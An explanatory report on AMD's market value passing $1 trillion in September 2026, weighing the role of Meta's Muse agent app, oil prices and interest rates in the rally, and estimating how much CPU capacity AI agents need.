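# AMD's rise past a $1 trillion market value in September 2026

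## What happened on September 21, 2026, and what does a $1 trillion market value measure?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer processors. On Monday, September 21, 2026, its market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Its shares rose 9.95% that day and closed at a record $615.52. Market value, or market capitalization, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, meaning all the shares that investors, employees and managers hold.

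AMD was the fourth US chipmaker to reach the mark, after Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, according to *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Some short accounts omit Micron. TSMC of Taiwan and SK hynix of South Korea have also passed $1 trillion. AMD's shares later closed as high as $649.42 (Equibles, 2026), but by December 3 they had fallen to $490.43, which gave the company a market value of $804.3 billion (Stifel, 2026).

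### AMD and the terms of its business

AMD, of Santa Clara, California, designs chips that outside manufacturers, chiefly TSMC, produce. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) listed those manufacturers' ability to deliver enough chips on time among its risks. The company has three segments, described in detail in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Data Center sells processors and networking equipment for buildings where companies run large numbers of servers. Client and Gaming sells processors for desktop and notebook PCs, graphics cards, and custom chips for game consoles. Embedded sells chips for equipment such as cars, industrial machines and medical devices. In the quarter that ended June 27, 2026, Data Center brought in $6.7 billion of the company's $11.5 billion in revenue, Client and Gaming $3.8 billion, and Embedded a little under $1 billion.

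Most of the Data Center business comes from two kinds of processor. A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose processor that runs programs such as operating systems, databases and browsers. AMD calls its server CPUs EPYC. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but running an AI model also consists largely of repeating the same simple arithmetic over large blocks of numbers, and GPUs now run most AI models. AMD calls its data center GPUs Instinct. A server full of GPUs still needs CPUs, which prepare the data, pass it to the GPUs and run the surrounding software.

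This equipment handles two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large set of examples. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as people use the model. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools as well as writing text. To fix a faulty program, for instance, an agent may search the files, edit one, run a test, read the result and try again.

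The largest buyers of data center chips include the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. AI developers also place very large orders, usually stated in gigawatts (billions of watts) of electric power that the installed equipment draws. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed in 2026 to deploy up to 2 gigawatts.

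Gigawatts are a useful unit for planning data centers, where the supply of electricity limits what a company can install. They are less useful to an investor, who cannot convert them into revenue without knowing which product the customer will take, how much power it draws and what it costs. If each chip of a new generation draws twice the power of the old one, an order for the same number of gigawatts covers about half as many chips. The Anthropic agreement is for "up to" 2 gigawatts, so that figure is a maximum.

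### The day's trading

AMD's shares rose on each of the three trading days before September 21. They gained 1.6% on Wednesday, September 16, ending the day at $512.50 (Edgeman, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading 1.6% Higher*). On Thursday they gained 6.4% and reached $545.09 (Walen, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Up 6.4%*). On Friday they gained another 2.7%, for a last price of $559.82 (Walen, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading 2.7% Higher*).

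At 9:43 a.m. on Monday, 13 minutes after the New York market opened, AMD stood at $593.735, up 6.06%, with a market value of $969.3 billion. These figures are from 金融界's *AMD涨超6%再度创下历史新高* (2026), a flash report on a Chinese financial news site. The price was already above the June 30 high of $584.73 reported in Dow Jones Newswires' *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Stock Rises 8.1%, Outperforms Market* (2026).

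The Reuters story reporting that AMD's market value had passed $1 trillion appeared on KSL at 10:20 a.m. New York time, with an update at 11:31. According to the story, AMD shares were up 9.6% at $613.31. Intel, AMD's longtime rival in CPUs, was up about 11.8%. Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, was up 4.5%, and the broader index of chip shares was up 2.7%.

AMD's shares then slipped a little. At 1:05 p.m. they were up 9%, at about $610, according to StockStory's *AMD, Intel, and Qualcomm Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026). TechSpot's *AMD just joined the $1 trillion club, beating Intel to the milestone* (2026), time-stamped 15:08, listed them at $607.24. By then Qualcomm's gain had grown to nearly 8.3%, but Broadcom was up only 1.2%. TechSpot put the market value of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, at about $5.48 trillion and Intel's at $643.5 billion.

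AMD's shares rose late in the day to reach their closing price. A second Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026), gives the final figures for the other companies. Intel closed up 12.2%, Arm, which licenses CPU designs to other chipmakers, 17%, and Meta, which buys AMD's chips, 11.4%. The PHLX semiconductor index of chip shares rose 4.3%, less than half AMD's gain. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose 2.26% to its first record close since June 2. The rally was much weaker outside technology. In the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, only 1.4 shares rose for each one that fell, and more members hit new lows (29) than new highs (7).

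Intel, Arm and AMD, which all depend heavily on CPUs, gained far more than Broadcom had by mid-afternoon. In *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, Venema (2026) attributed the rise to optimism about Muse, Meta's new AI agent. In *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*, Ruberry (2026) also mentioned the milestone alongside the app's success. StockStory instead pointed to trade talks between the US and China and to falling oil prices and bond yields.

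AMD closed at $615.52 on September 21, though some accounts give that figure as the day's high. Smith (2026), in *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time*, called it a record closing price. It is 9.95% above Friday's $559.82. That percentage alone doesn't show whether $615.52 was the close or the high, but a German market note, *AMD-Aktie mit +10%* (2026), listed the same 9.95% gain beside an after-hours price of about $621.50, which places the figure at the end of regular trading. The day's high was therefore at least $615.52.

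Smith also put the five-session gain at about 25%, which must include Monday. A 25% rise to $615.52 implies a starting price of about $492, slightly below AMD's close of roughly $504 on Tuesday, September 15. From $492, the shares had gained about 14% by Friday evening, and Monday added somewhat less than half of the total dollar gain.

Sources differ on AMD's share price at the start of the year. StatMuse's *amd price chart by year* lists the last close of 2025 as $214.16, which makes the gain to September 21 187%. TechSpot gave a starting price of $223.47, which makes the gain 175%. TechSpot's price is probably the close of the first trading day of January, since StatMuse lists the year's opening price as $218.90. Investors normally measure a year's gain from the last close of the previous year, and the 185% gain that Reuters reported during the session fits that base much better.

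### The share count and the $1 trillion line

Dividing $1 trillion by the number of AMD's shares gives the price at which the company reaches the mark. The difficulty is that AMD publishes more than one number. The cover of AMD's annual report has 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding as of January 30, 2026:

$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,630,410,843 ≈ $613.34

For the second quarter, AMD reported an average of 1,632 million "basic" shares, the shares in existence over the period. That count lowers the threshold to about $612.75 a share. AMD also reported 1,659 million "diluted" shares, which include shares it may have to issue under existing stock awards and similar rights. That count lowers the threshold further, to $602.77. The early quotation from 金融界 implies a count of about 1,632.5 million shares ($969.3 billion divided by $593.735).

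The table applies each count to three of Monday's prices.

| Share count | Shares (millions) | Price needed for $1 trillion | Value at $613.31 (late morning) | Value at $607.24 (about 3 p.m.) | Value at $615.52 (close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's annual report, cover | 1,630.4 | $613.34 | $999.9 billion | $990.1 billion | $1,003.6 billion |
| AMD's second quarter, basic | 1,632 | $612.75 | $1,000.9 billion | $991.0 billion | $1,004.5 billion |
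| Implied by 金融界 | 1,632.5 | $612.56 | $1,001.2 billion | $991.3 billion | $1,004.8 billion |
| AMD's second quarter, diluted | 1,659 | $602.77 | $1,017.5 billion | $1,007.4 billion | $1,021.1 billion |

At $613.31, the price in the Reuters story, AMD was worth more than $1 trillion on the second-quarter average share count but was three cents a share short on the count from the annual report. On the diluted count, it had passed $1 trillion earlier in the morning and was still above it at around 3 p.m. On the basic average, it passed $1 trillion in the morning, fell to about $991 billion in the afternoon and passed it again before the close. The exact time AMD became a trillion-dollar company therefore depends on which share count is used. The date is the same on all four counts, since the closing price puts AMD above $1 trillion on each of them.

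Headline market values conventionally use shares outstanding and exclude shares that a company has yet to issue, so the diluted count is the least suitable of the four. The best choice is normally the latest count on the cover of a quarterly or annual report. AMD filed its next quarterly report on November 4, too late for the September calculation. Equibles' figures for November 13, $875.9 billion at $534.06 a share, work out to about 1,640 million shares, as do Stifel's for December 3. With that many shares, AMD would be worth $1 trillion again at about $609.76 a share, which is lower than the price it needed in September but about 24% above the December 3 price.

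AMD's annual report also gives a market value, but a narrower one. US securities rules require companies to report the value of the shares that "non-affiliates" hold, which excludes directors, executives and others with influence over the company. AMD put this at $232.3 billion for the end of June 2025, using a share price of $143.81. By September 21, 2026, less than fifteen months later, the price had more than quadrupled while the number of shares had barely changed, so almost all of the growth in AMD's market value came from the higher share price.

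### What market value does not measure

A company's market value is the total price of its shares, not money it has raised. AMD's market value grew by about $91 billion between Friday's close and Monday's ($55.70 a share on 1,632 million shares). The people who bought shares on September 21 paid the people who sold them, so the increase added nothing to AMD's cash. At the end of June AMD held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments. A high share price does help a company indirectly, because it can pay employees or buy other businesses with fewer shares.

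Shareholders own a claim on AMD's future profits, so its market value reflects the profits they expect over many years rather than its current sales. Four quarters like the second quarter of 2026 would bring AMD about $46 billion in revenue, less than a twentieth of $1 trillion. On the day of the record, shareholders were paying about 41 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to the Reuters story on KSL.

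The shareholders also could not all have sold at $615.52. The market price comes from the small part of the shares that change hands. In the week before the record, Walen gave AMD's average volume as 33.4 million shares a session, about 2% of the total. At that pace, it would take about 49 sessions for trading volume to equal the total number of shares. Holders who tried to sell much faster would soon run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept less. If a buyer wanted the whole company, many owners would hold out for more than the market price.

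## Did Meta's Muse app cause the rally?

Muse probably contributed to AMD's rise on September 21 but is unlikely to explain it all. Companies that depend on CPUs, which AI agents use heavily, gained much more than most other chipmakers that day. But Muse had already been near the top of the App Store for ten days. Oil prices and bond yields were also falling, and investors were returning to AI shares after a sell-off the week before.

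### What Muse does

Meta announced Muse, an AI agent for consumers, on Tuesday, September 8. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that users message in a chat resembling a text thread, and that takes more initiative and works for longer than a typical chatbot. A user might ask it to book a trip, lower a bill or sell a car. According to Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for permission before it sends an email or buys something. Meta launched it only in the US, free for most purposes, with subscriptions for people who want more.

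Chipmakers have an interest in Muse because it needs more computing power than a simple chatbot. A chatbot needs it mainly while writing a reply, but Muse also needs it to operate the browser, check its own actions and carry on with long tasks in the background. Each user's agent runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a computer that exists in software and usually shares a physical server with many others. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet.

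### What first place in the App Store measures

Three days after its launch, Muse was second in the App Store's charts with about 83,000 US iPhone downloads, according to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026). By Friday, September 18, it was first among free iPhone apps in the US. It was still first, ahead of ChatGPT, on the Tuesday after the rally, according to *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026).

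Apple does not publish its formula for the chart, but the ranking mainly reflects how many people have recently downloaded an app, compared with other apps in the same country. It does not measure how many people use the app, how often they return or how much computing power their use requires. An established app such as ChatGPT is at a disadvantage because many of the people who want it already have it.

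An app can also rank high with relatively few downloads. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the AI model family behind Muse, and its older Meta AI app climbed 52 places overnight into the US top five. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated about 46,000 US iPhone downloads that day, according to index.vn. That is very few new users for a company that builds data centers for billions of people.

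Meta can also push an app up the chart by promoting it to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Promotion has a lasting effect on rank because early success in the App Store leads to more. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) explains that a new app gets little visibility until it has ratings. Meta avoided that problem when it introduced the Meta AI app in 2025 by renaming its existing smart-glasses app, which already had 2.5 million downloads.

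Downloads that come from promotion may not lead to regular use. Meta built Threads, its rival to Twitter, on top of Instagram, and Mark Zuckerberg claimed more than 100 million users five days after its launch in July 2023. About two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported a drop in engagement. On September 21, investors could see that many Americans were trying Muse, but they couldn't know how many would still be using it a month later.

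### From a popular app to AMD's sales

Venema credited optimism about Muse for the gains of Intel, AMD and Arm. Ruberry called Meta a "key AMD customer", which is why Muse would matter to AMD in particular. The reasoning is that a popular agent needs more computing power, so Meta will buy more of AMD's chips. Each step is plausible but uncertain.

More use of Muse means more computing, since every user has a virtual machine, but Meta doesn't necessarily need more chips than it had already planned to buy. Muse was long in development, and Meta presumably prepared servers for it. A successful launch might at first only fill those servers, and Meta might buy more later if growth exceeded the plan.

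Meta might also buy any extra chips from another supplier. In its launch statement, Meta did not name the chips that Muse runs on, and it also buys from Nvidia and designs its own. Meta had already agreed to buy large quantities of AMD's GPUs before Muse appeared, so the app's success made it more likely that Meta would buy everything it had agreed to. That is worth something to AMD's shareholders, but less than a new order.

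AMD would then have to make the chips. On its November earnings call, management said that demand exceeded supply, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report with a translated transcript. A company short of supply cannot fill every new order quickly, so more demand from Meta would mostly have raised AMD's sales in later years or let it charge more.

Muse alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the price move. The app didn't reach 10 million users until October, and even spread over that many, the day's $91 billion gain in AMD's market value comes to about $9,100 per user. That is far more than AMD could plausibly earn from someone using a mostly free app. Spread over a billion users, the gain would be a more plausible $91 each. Anyone who bought AMD because of Muse was therefore betting that agents in general would become very common, and that Muse was an early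 sign of this.

### Timing and the gains of other companies

Muse was second in the chart on September 11 and first by the following Friday, so its ranking was not new on Monday, and AMD's shares had already been rising for three days. If investors had reacted to the ranking as soon as it was public, most of the effect should have come before the weekend. But investors don't all notice an app at the same moment, and some of AMD's gain during the previous week may have come from growing interest in Muse.

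Muse's effect on Meta's shares is much better supported than its effect on AMD's. Wells Fargo had just raised its price target for Meta, the price the bank's analysts expect the shares to reach, after the launch of Muse. The Reuters closing report in The Straits Times connects this to Meta's 11.4% gain and does not link Muse to chip shares. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Meta, rose 4.16%, more than any other sector, while information technology rose 2.4%.

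The best evidence for the Muse explanation is the difference in gains among chipmakers. Arm, Intel and AMD all gained more than twice as much as the PHLX chip index. Since AMD and Intel belong to that index, its other members must on average have gained less than its 4.3%. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) lists Marvell, which makes networking and custom AI chips, at 5.4%, and Broadcom's gain by mid-afternoon was much smaller. A new belief that agents will be popular would favor CPUs, because agents run ordinary software such as browsers as well as AI models, while a general return to AI shares would not obviously favor CPUs over the other chips in an AI data center.

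Intel and Arm, whose designs compete with AMD's server CPUs, both gained more than AMD. If investors had mainly expected Meta to buy more from AMD, AMD should have gained more than its competitors. Investors seem to have been buying companies connected with CPUs, whoever Meta's supplier was. Muse may have prompted that, but so may any other news that made agents or CPUs look more valuable.

### Oil, interest rates and the return to AI shares

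The Reuters story on KSL about AMD's milestone does not mention Muse. It quotes Thomas Hayes of the investment firm Great Hill Capital: "Money is moving back into the AI trade." Chip shares had been weak over the summer as investors questioned how much the hyperscalers were spending on AI. The US-Iran conflict had also raised oil prices, and investors expected interest rates to stay high. On September 21 the chip index reached its highest level in more than a month.

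Warnings from leaders of AI companies about the technology's dangers had added another reason for caution the previous week, setting off a global sell-off in technology shares. The Nasdaq still ended that week up 0.7%, according to The Brussels Times, so it had recovered its losses by Friday. Monday's gain took the index to a record and was more than a recovery from the sell-off.

Oil prices and bond yields moved in investors' favor on the same day. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell more than 3.5%, according to International Business Times' *Stocks Resume Gains After a Negative Week. Nasdaq Composite Reaches New Record* (2026). Traders hoped the US and Iran would make progress at that week's United Nations meeting, although they were still exchanging threats. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below 5%. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth told Reuters that oil and the ten-year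 yield had "shifted from being headwinds to tailwinds".

Cheaper oil lowers inflation, which gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, less reason to raise interest rates. It had raised them the week before, for the first time in three years. Lower rates help shares because investors value future profits at a discount that grows with the interest rate. At a rate of 9%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24 today. At 8% it is worth $46.32, or 9.7% more.

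That calculation also shows why lower yields cannot explain most of AMD's rise. To add 10% to the value of profits ten years away, the discount rate would have to fall by about one percentage point. For profits 20 years away, it would have to fall by about half a point. Even a half-point fall in one day would have been major financial news, but Reuters described only a retreat from recent highs. Lower rates should also help most companies, yet many shares outside technology fell.

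Investors may have become more willing to take risks, which could have had a larger effect. There is some evidence of this in Bitcoin's rise of more than 6% to its highest level in over seven months, since Bitcoin has no connection with Muse or AMD's sales. Lower valuations could also have encouraged investors to buy shares that Monday. On September 18, the S&P 500 traded at just under 19 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2023.

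Hayes told Reuters that investors believed AI was the only area that could do well in an economic slowdown brought on by the Federal Reserve. On that view, people bought AMD because they feared high rates would hurt everything else. This fits poorly with Hogan's remark, which implies that they bought because the pressure from rates was easing. Some investors may have had one reason and some the other, and the share price doesn't show which was more common.

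### Separating AMD's gain from the market's

Economists who want to isolate the effect of a piece of news often use an event study. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day, and subtract this from the actual change. A simple version is:

abnormal return = the share's return − (β × the index's return)

Beta (β) is how strongly the share usually responds to the chip index. AMD gained 9.95% and the index 4.3%. If AMD normally moves exactly with the index (β = 1), 5.65 percentage points are left to explain. With a beta of 1.5, 3.5 points are left, and with a beta of 2, only 1.35. These betas are illustrations, but volatile shares such as AMD's often move more than their index. AMD had also gained 6.4% on the previous Thursday, so an unexplained move of a few points was not unusual for it.

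The chip index is an imperfect measure of general market sentiment because news about agents could have raised it too. If so, subtracting its whole gain would remove part of the effect being studied. The Nasdaq, which rose 2.26%, covers more companies, and with a beta of 2 it leaves 5.4 points of AMD's gain unexplained. With either index, the remainder includes everything that affected AMD more than the market that day, whether or not it was related to Muse.

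A single day's prices can therefore show that AMD gained more than the market and that companies dependent on CPUs did especially well, but not how much AMD would have gained without Muse, because the news about oil, yields and Meta came at the same time. Explanations published that day add little, since Venema's article appeared 12 minutes after the market closed and Reuters had published its account of AMD's rise during the morning.

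### Muse's users since September

Muse kept growing after the rally. In *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that the app had passed both marks by October 1. Only 23 apps had ever reported such fast growth. Sensor Tower then estimated 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of the launch, a pace that only 11 other apps had matched. It put seven-day retention, the share of users who return a week after installing, at 30%. If that rate applied to all 10.2 million downloads, about 3 million users returned after a week.

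On AMD's earnings call on November 3, chief executive Lisa Su said that more than 10 million people had activated Muse agents in the first six weeks. That is close to Sensor Tower's estimate, but activating an agent differs from downloading an app. People can also use Muse on the web, and someone who activates an agent may never return to it. Su, whose company sells chips to Meta, cited Muse and an OpenAI product called Dots as examples of how quickly personal agents were spreading.

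Su also said that cloud companies had added a great deal of EPYC capacity during the third quarter for personal and business agents. This supports the idea that agents increase demand for AMD's CPUs, but it is weaker evidence about Muse, which launched less than three weeks before the quarter ended. Su named Meta among the customers running AMD's newest GPU systems, but nothing in the transcript published by Eastmoney links those systems, or any particular chip order, to Muse.

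AMD's share price has not followed the app's growth. By December 3, the price was slightly below its level at the start of the five-day rally, although millions more people had tried Muse.

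## Why do AI agents need more CPUs?

AI agents need more CPUs because they do much of their work with ordinary software tools, such as browsers and databases, which run on CPUs. How many more they need is uncertain. In published measurements, tools take from a tenth to nearly nine tenths of an agent's running time, yet a typical agent leaves its CPU idle for most of a session. AMD's forecast of a $220 billion server CPU market by 2030 therefore assumes either a very large number of agents or much heavier use by each one. AMD also has several competitors for those sales.

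### One task, step by step

When a user asks an agent to book a flight, the AI model runs on GPUs, usually in a different server from the rest of the agent. According to *Tide* (2026), a paper on the memory that hosted agents use, each agent has its own small virtual machine on a CPU server, which holds the agent program, the files the agent works on and the tools it starts. The agent program is ordinary software that sends text to the model and carries out the actions in the model's replies. The table applies the division of work in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) to the flight booking.

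| Step | What happens | Chip at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent program combines the request, its instructions and the user's saved preferences into a prompt | CPU |
| 2 | The model reads the prompt and writes a plan and a first action, such as opening an airline's website | GPU |
| 3 | The virtual machine starts a browser, which fetches the page and runs its scripts | CPU, with pauses for the network |
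| 4 | The agent program extracts flights and prices from the page and adds them to the prompt | CPU |
| 5 | The model reads the results and writes a short program to compare total prices, including baggage | GPU |
| 6 | The virtual machine runs that program | CPU |
| 7 | The model chooses a flight and writes the entries for the booking form | GPU |
| 8 | The agent program checks the action against its rules, asks the user for permission and submits the form | CPU |

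In a real task, an agent usually repeats the middle steps many times. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) reports an average of 6 to 14 rounds for web searches and up to 37 for coding tasks.

A CPU contains many cores, and each can run a program independently. One agent rarely needs more than a few cores, because most of its steps happen in sequence. But a company that runs a million agents has a million virtual machines at different steps, and thousands of them may need a core at the same moment. While one agent waits for the model, another can use its core. Agents can't share memory as easily, because the browser, open pages and files of a half-finished booking have to stay in memory until the next step.

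*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the CPU and memory use of AI coding agents on a 24-core machine with 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Across 144 coding tasks, an agent used 8–13% of one core on average. Its memory use started at about 0.2 GB but could jump to 2–4 GB during a test run. If every agent reserved its peak amount, the machine would run out of memory at 32 to 64 agents, while using less than 36% of its CPU capacity.

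### Host CPUs and agent servers

AI data centers use CPUs in two places. A host CPU, or head node, supports the GPUs in its server, so demand for host CPUs depends on how many GPUs customers install. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the July announcement of its newest products, lists 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every four GPUs, in Helios, a full cabinet of equipment that works as one computer. The usual ratio had been one to eight and could reach one to one, according to Huxiu's *英伟达发布自研数据中心CPU Vera，黄仁勋称CPU将成为新增长引擎* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

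The tools that agents use mostly run on separate servers, which may contain no GPUs. Demand for these servers depends on the number of agents and how heavily each one uses its tools. AMD's design for this market is called Helion. A Helion cabinet can hold 144 of AMD's newest server CPUs, code-named Venice, which together can run nearly 74,000 threads at once (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). A thread is one stream of instructions, and each Venice core can handle two at a time.

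The seller of a complete GPU cabinet normally chooses its host CPU, so AMD's cabinets contain EPYC chips and Nvidia's contain Nvidia's own. AMD can still sell host CPUs to companies that design their own AI chips, such as OpenAI, which chose EPYC for its first custom system. Buyers of agent servers, however, can choose any CPU that runs their software.

### How much of an agent's time and energy goes to CPUs?

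Four research groups have measured this. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a much faster GPU. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs. Choi and colleagues, from Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, ran seven sets of test tasks on a rented server with an AMD CPU and accessed the model over the internet. Zheng and colleagues used the coding tasks described above. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of three open-source agents and records from a commercial platform. The team includes employees of AMD, Amazon and Microsoft.

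| Study | Task | Tools' share of running time | Average CPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Answering questions from a large document collection | 81–89% | not given |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding | 25–65% | not given |
| Choi and colleagues | Answering questions from a document collection | 62% | 86% of a core |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding | 39% | 22% of a core |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | 10.5% | 14% of a core |
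| Zheng and colleagues | Coding | 13–24% | 8–13% of a core |
| Park and colleagues | Coding, command-line work and research | 13–48% | idle over 80% of the time |

Choi and colleagues do not define their unit of CPU use, but their figures make sense only as shares of one core.

The highest shares come from searches in which Raj and colleagues had the CPU compare each question with a 115 GB document collection by an exact method. Many commercial systems use approximate methods that need far less computation. Huxiu reports that CPU tool work takes 50–90% of an agent's time, which is well above most of the results in the table.

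Running time also overstates the work that CPUs do. In Choi and colleagues' web searches, the agent spent 49% of its time waiting for outside web services, while its own CPU did little. In Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks, 31–48% of the total time went to setting up the virtual workspace, which better software could shorten. The column for average CPU use is more useful for estimating how many CPUs a data center will buy, and it shows at most a quarter of a core for coding and web search.

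Only Raj and colleagues measured energy. CPUs used 61% of it in document search. In coding, they used 10–16% when the machine handled a few tasks at a time and 33% when it handled 128. These figures exclude the power the chips draw when idle. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and each ran on a single GPU. The largest commercial models need many GPUs, so CPUs probably use a smaller share of the energy. *KAIROS* (2026), a paper on saving power in agent systems, treats the GPU side as the main consumer of power.

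### How many servers would a million agents need?

The measurements allow a rough calculation for a million agents that are all in the middle of a task. Each assumption below could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Each agent uses 20% of a core on average, near the top of the range for coding | 200,000 cores of work |
| The operator keeps cores half busy, to leave room for bursts | 400,000 cores |
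| Each agent holds 2 GB of memory | 2,000 terabytes (TB) |
| Each server has two 256-core CPUs and 2 TB of memory | 782 servers to supply the cores, 1,000 to supply the memory |

Memory is the tighter limit, so the operator needs 1,000 servers with 2,000 CPUs, or about half a core for each agent. If every agent searched documents as heavily as those of Choi and colleagues, using 86% of a core, the operator would need about 3,400 servers. Lighter agents would need fewer servers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes simple workspaces that use at most 0.2 GB of memory.

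The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek runs a real system of this kind. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) reports that about 160 servers, with 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory in total, handle about 380,000 agent workspaces at peak. About 90% of the workspaces use no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request. At that density, a million agents would need only about 330 of the servers in the example. But DeepSeek uses these workspaces to train and test its models, and a company with paying customers might leave more spare capacity.

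The 2,000 CPUs in the example, enough for a million agents, would cost only about $24 million, or $24 per agent. This assumes the same price per core as a 64-core CPU for agent servers, which costs about $3,000 according to Huxiu's *英伟达发布独立CPU Vera，AI Agent推动服务器CPU需求与价格双升* (2026). If all of the more than 10 million people who activated Muse ran an agent at the same time, the CPUs would cost about $240 million, less than 3% of the $8.5 billion that AMD's Data Center segment took in during the third quarter.

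The example leaves out some demand. AI developers also run agents to train new models, as DeepSeek does. An agent that compares flights adds to the load on airlines' servers. A cloud company that promises each customer four dedicated cores would need about eight times as many cores as the example allows.

### Forecasts of the server CPU market

AMD, which sells server CPUs, has raised its forecast for industry-wide sales of them twice in about a year. In November 2025, it expected sales to grow about 18% a year, to roughly $60 billion in 2030. In May 2026, it raised this to more than 35% a year and over $120 billion (AMD, 2026). By its November 3 earnings call, the forecast was about $220 billion, according to Eastmoney's transcript.

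| Forecaster | Market | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, November 2025 | All server CPUs | about $60 billion |
| AMD, May 2026 | All server CPUs | over $120 billion |
| AMD, November 2026 | All server CPUs | about $220 billion |
| UBS, by June 2026 | All server CPUs | $170 billion |
| Bank of America, by June 2026 | CPUs in separate agent servers | $70 billion |

AMD was not alone in expecting rapid growth. The two bank forecasts, reported by Huxiu, come from companies that do not sell CPUs, and UBS's was already well above AMD's May figure. Nvidia has also spoken of a $200 billion CPU market, but like AMD, it sells CPUs.

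AMD's first two forecasts both imply a market of about $26 billion to $27 billion in 2025. Reaching $220 billion from there in five years would require growth of about 53% a year. UBS starts from $30 billion, and its forecast implies growth of about 41% a year.

When an analyst asked in May why the forecast had doubled so quickly, chief executive Lisa Su said AMD had combined customers' long-term forecasts with its own analysis of their workloads. Customers know their own plans best, but they have reason to overstate them during a shortage. A cloud company that is unsure of its supply may place orders with both Intel and AMD to meet the same need, then cancel one. Higher prices also increase the market's size in dollars, and Huxiu reported that Intel and AMD had raised server CPU prices by 10–15% since February 2026.

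At the $24 an agent from the million-agent calculation, the $70 billion that Bank of America forecasts would buy CPUs for about 2.9 billion simultaneous agents in a single year. If each agent had four dedicated cores, it would buy enough for more than 370 million. Consumers who each book an occasional trip are unlikely to create that much demand, but the forecast could come true if companies run many agents for every employee, or if agents use much more CPU-intensive tools than those in the studies.

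### Who else sells CPUs for agents?

Intel is AMD's most direct competitor because its Xeon chips and AMD's EPYC chips run the same software without changes. Both use the x86 instruction set, the basic commands that a program can give a processor. By June, Intel's main production lines were running at full capacity, up from less than 80%, and customers waited up to six months for some models, according to Huxiu. Waits for some AMD chips had grown to eight to ten weeks. The shortage gave suppliers more bargaining power. Chinese cloud companies came under pressure to sign long-term supply deals, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*.

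Most of the other competitors use Arm's instruction set. Arm licenses its designs and now also sells its own data center chip, the AGI CPU. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design Arm-based CPUs (Graviton, Axion and Cobalt) for their own clouds, and can run customers' agents on them instead of on AMD or Intel chips. Much of the software that agents need, including browsers and the Linux operating system, already runs on Arm, but older business programs often still require x86.

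In June, Nvidia launched Vera, an Arm-based CPU that it also sells separately from its GPUs. Nvidia delivered the first systems to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both also buy from AMD. The search company Perplexity plans to use Vera as well, according to *CPUs return to AI spotlight as agentic workloads reshape data center demand* (Yu, 2026). Nvidia had also shipped hundreds of thousands of stand-alone servers with Grace, its previous CPU, according to *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* (Roach, 2026). Huxiu estimated that Nvidia's CPU revenue could reach nearly $20 billion in 2026, compared with UBS's estimate of $30 billion for the entire market in 2025.

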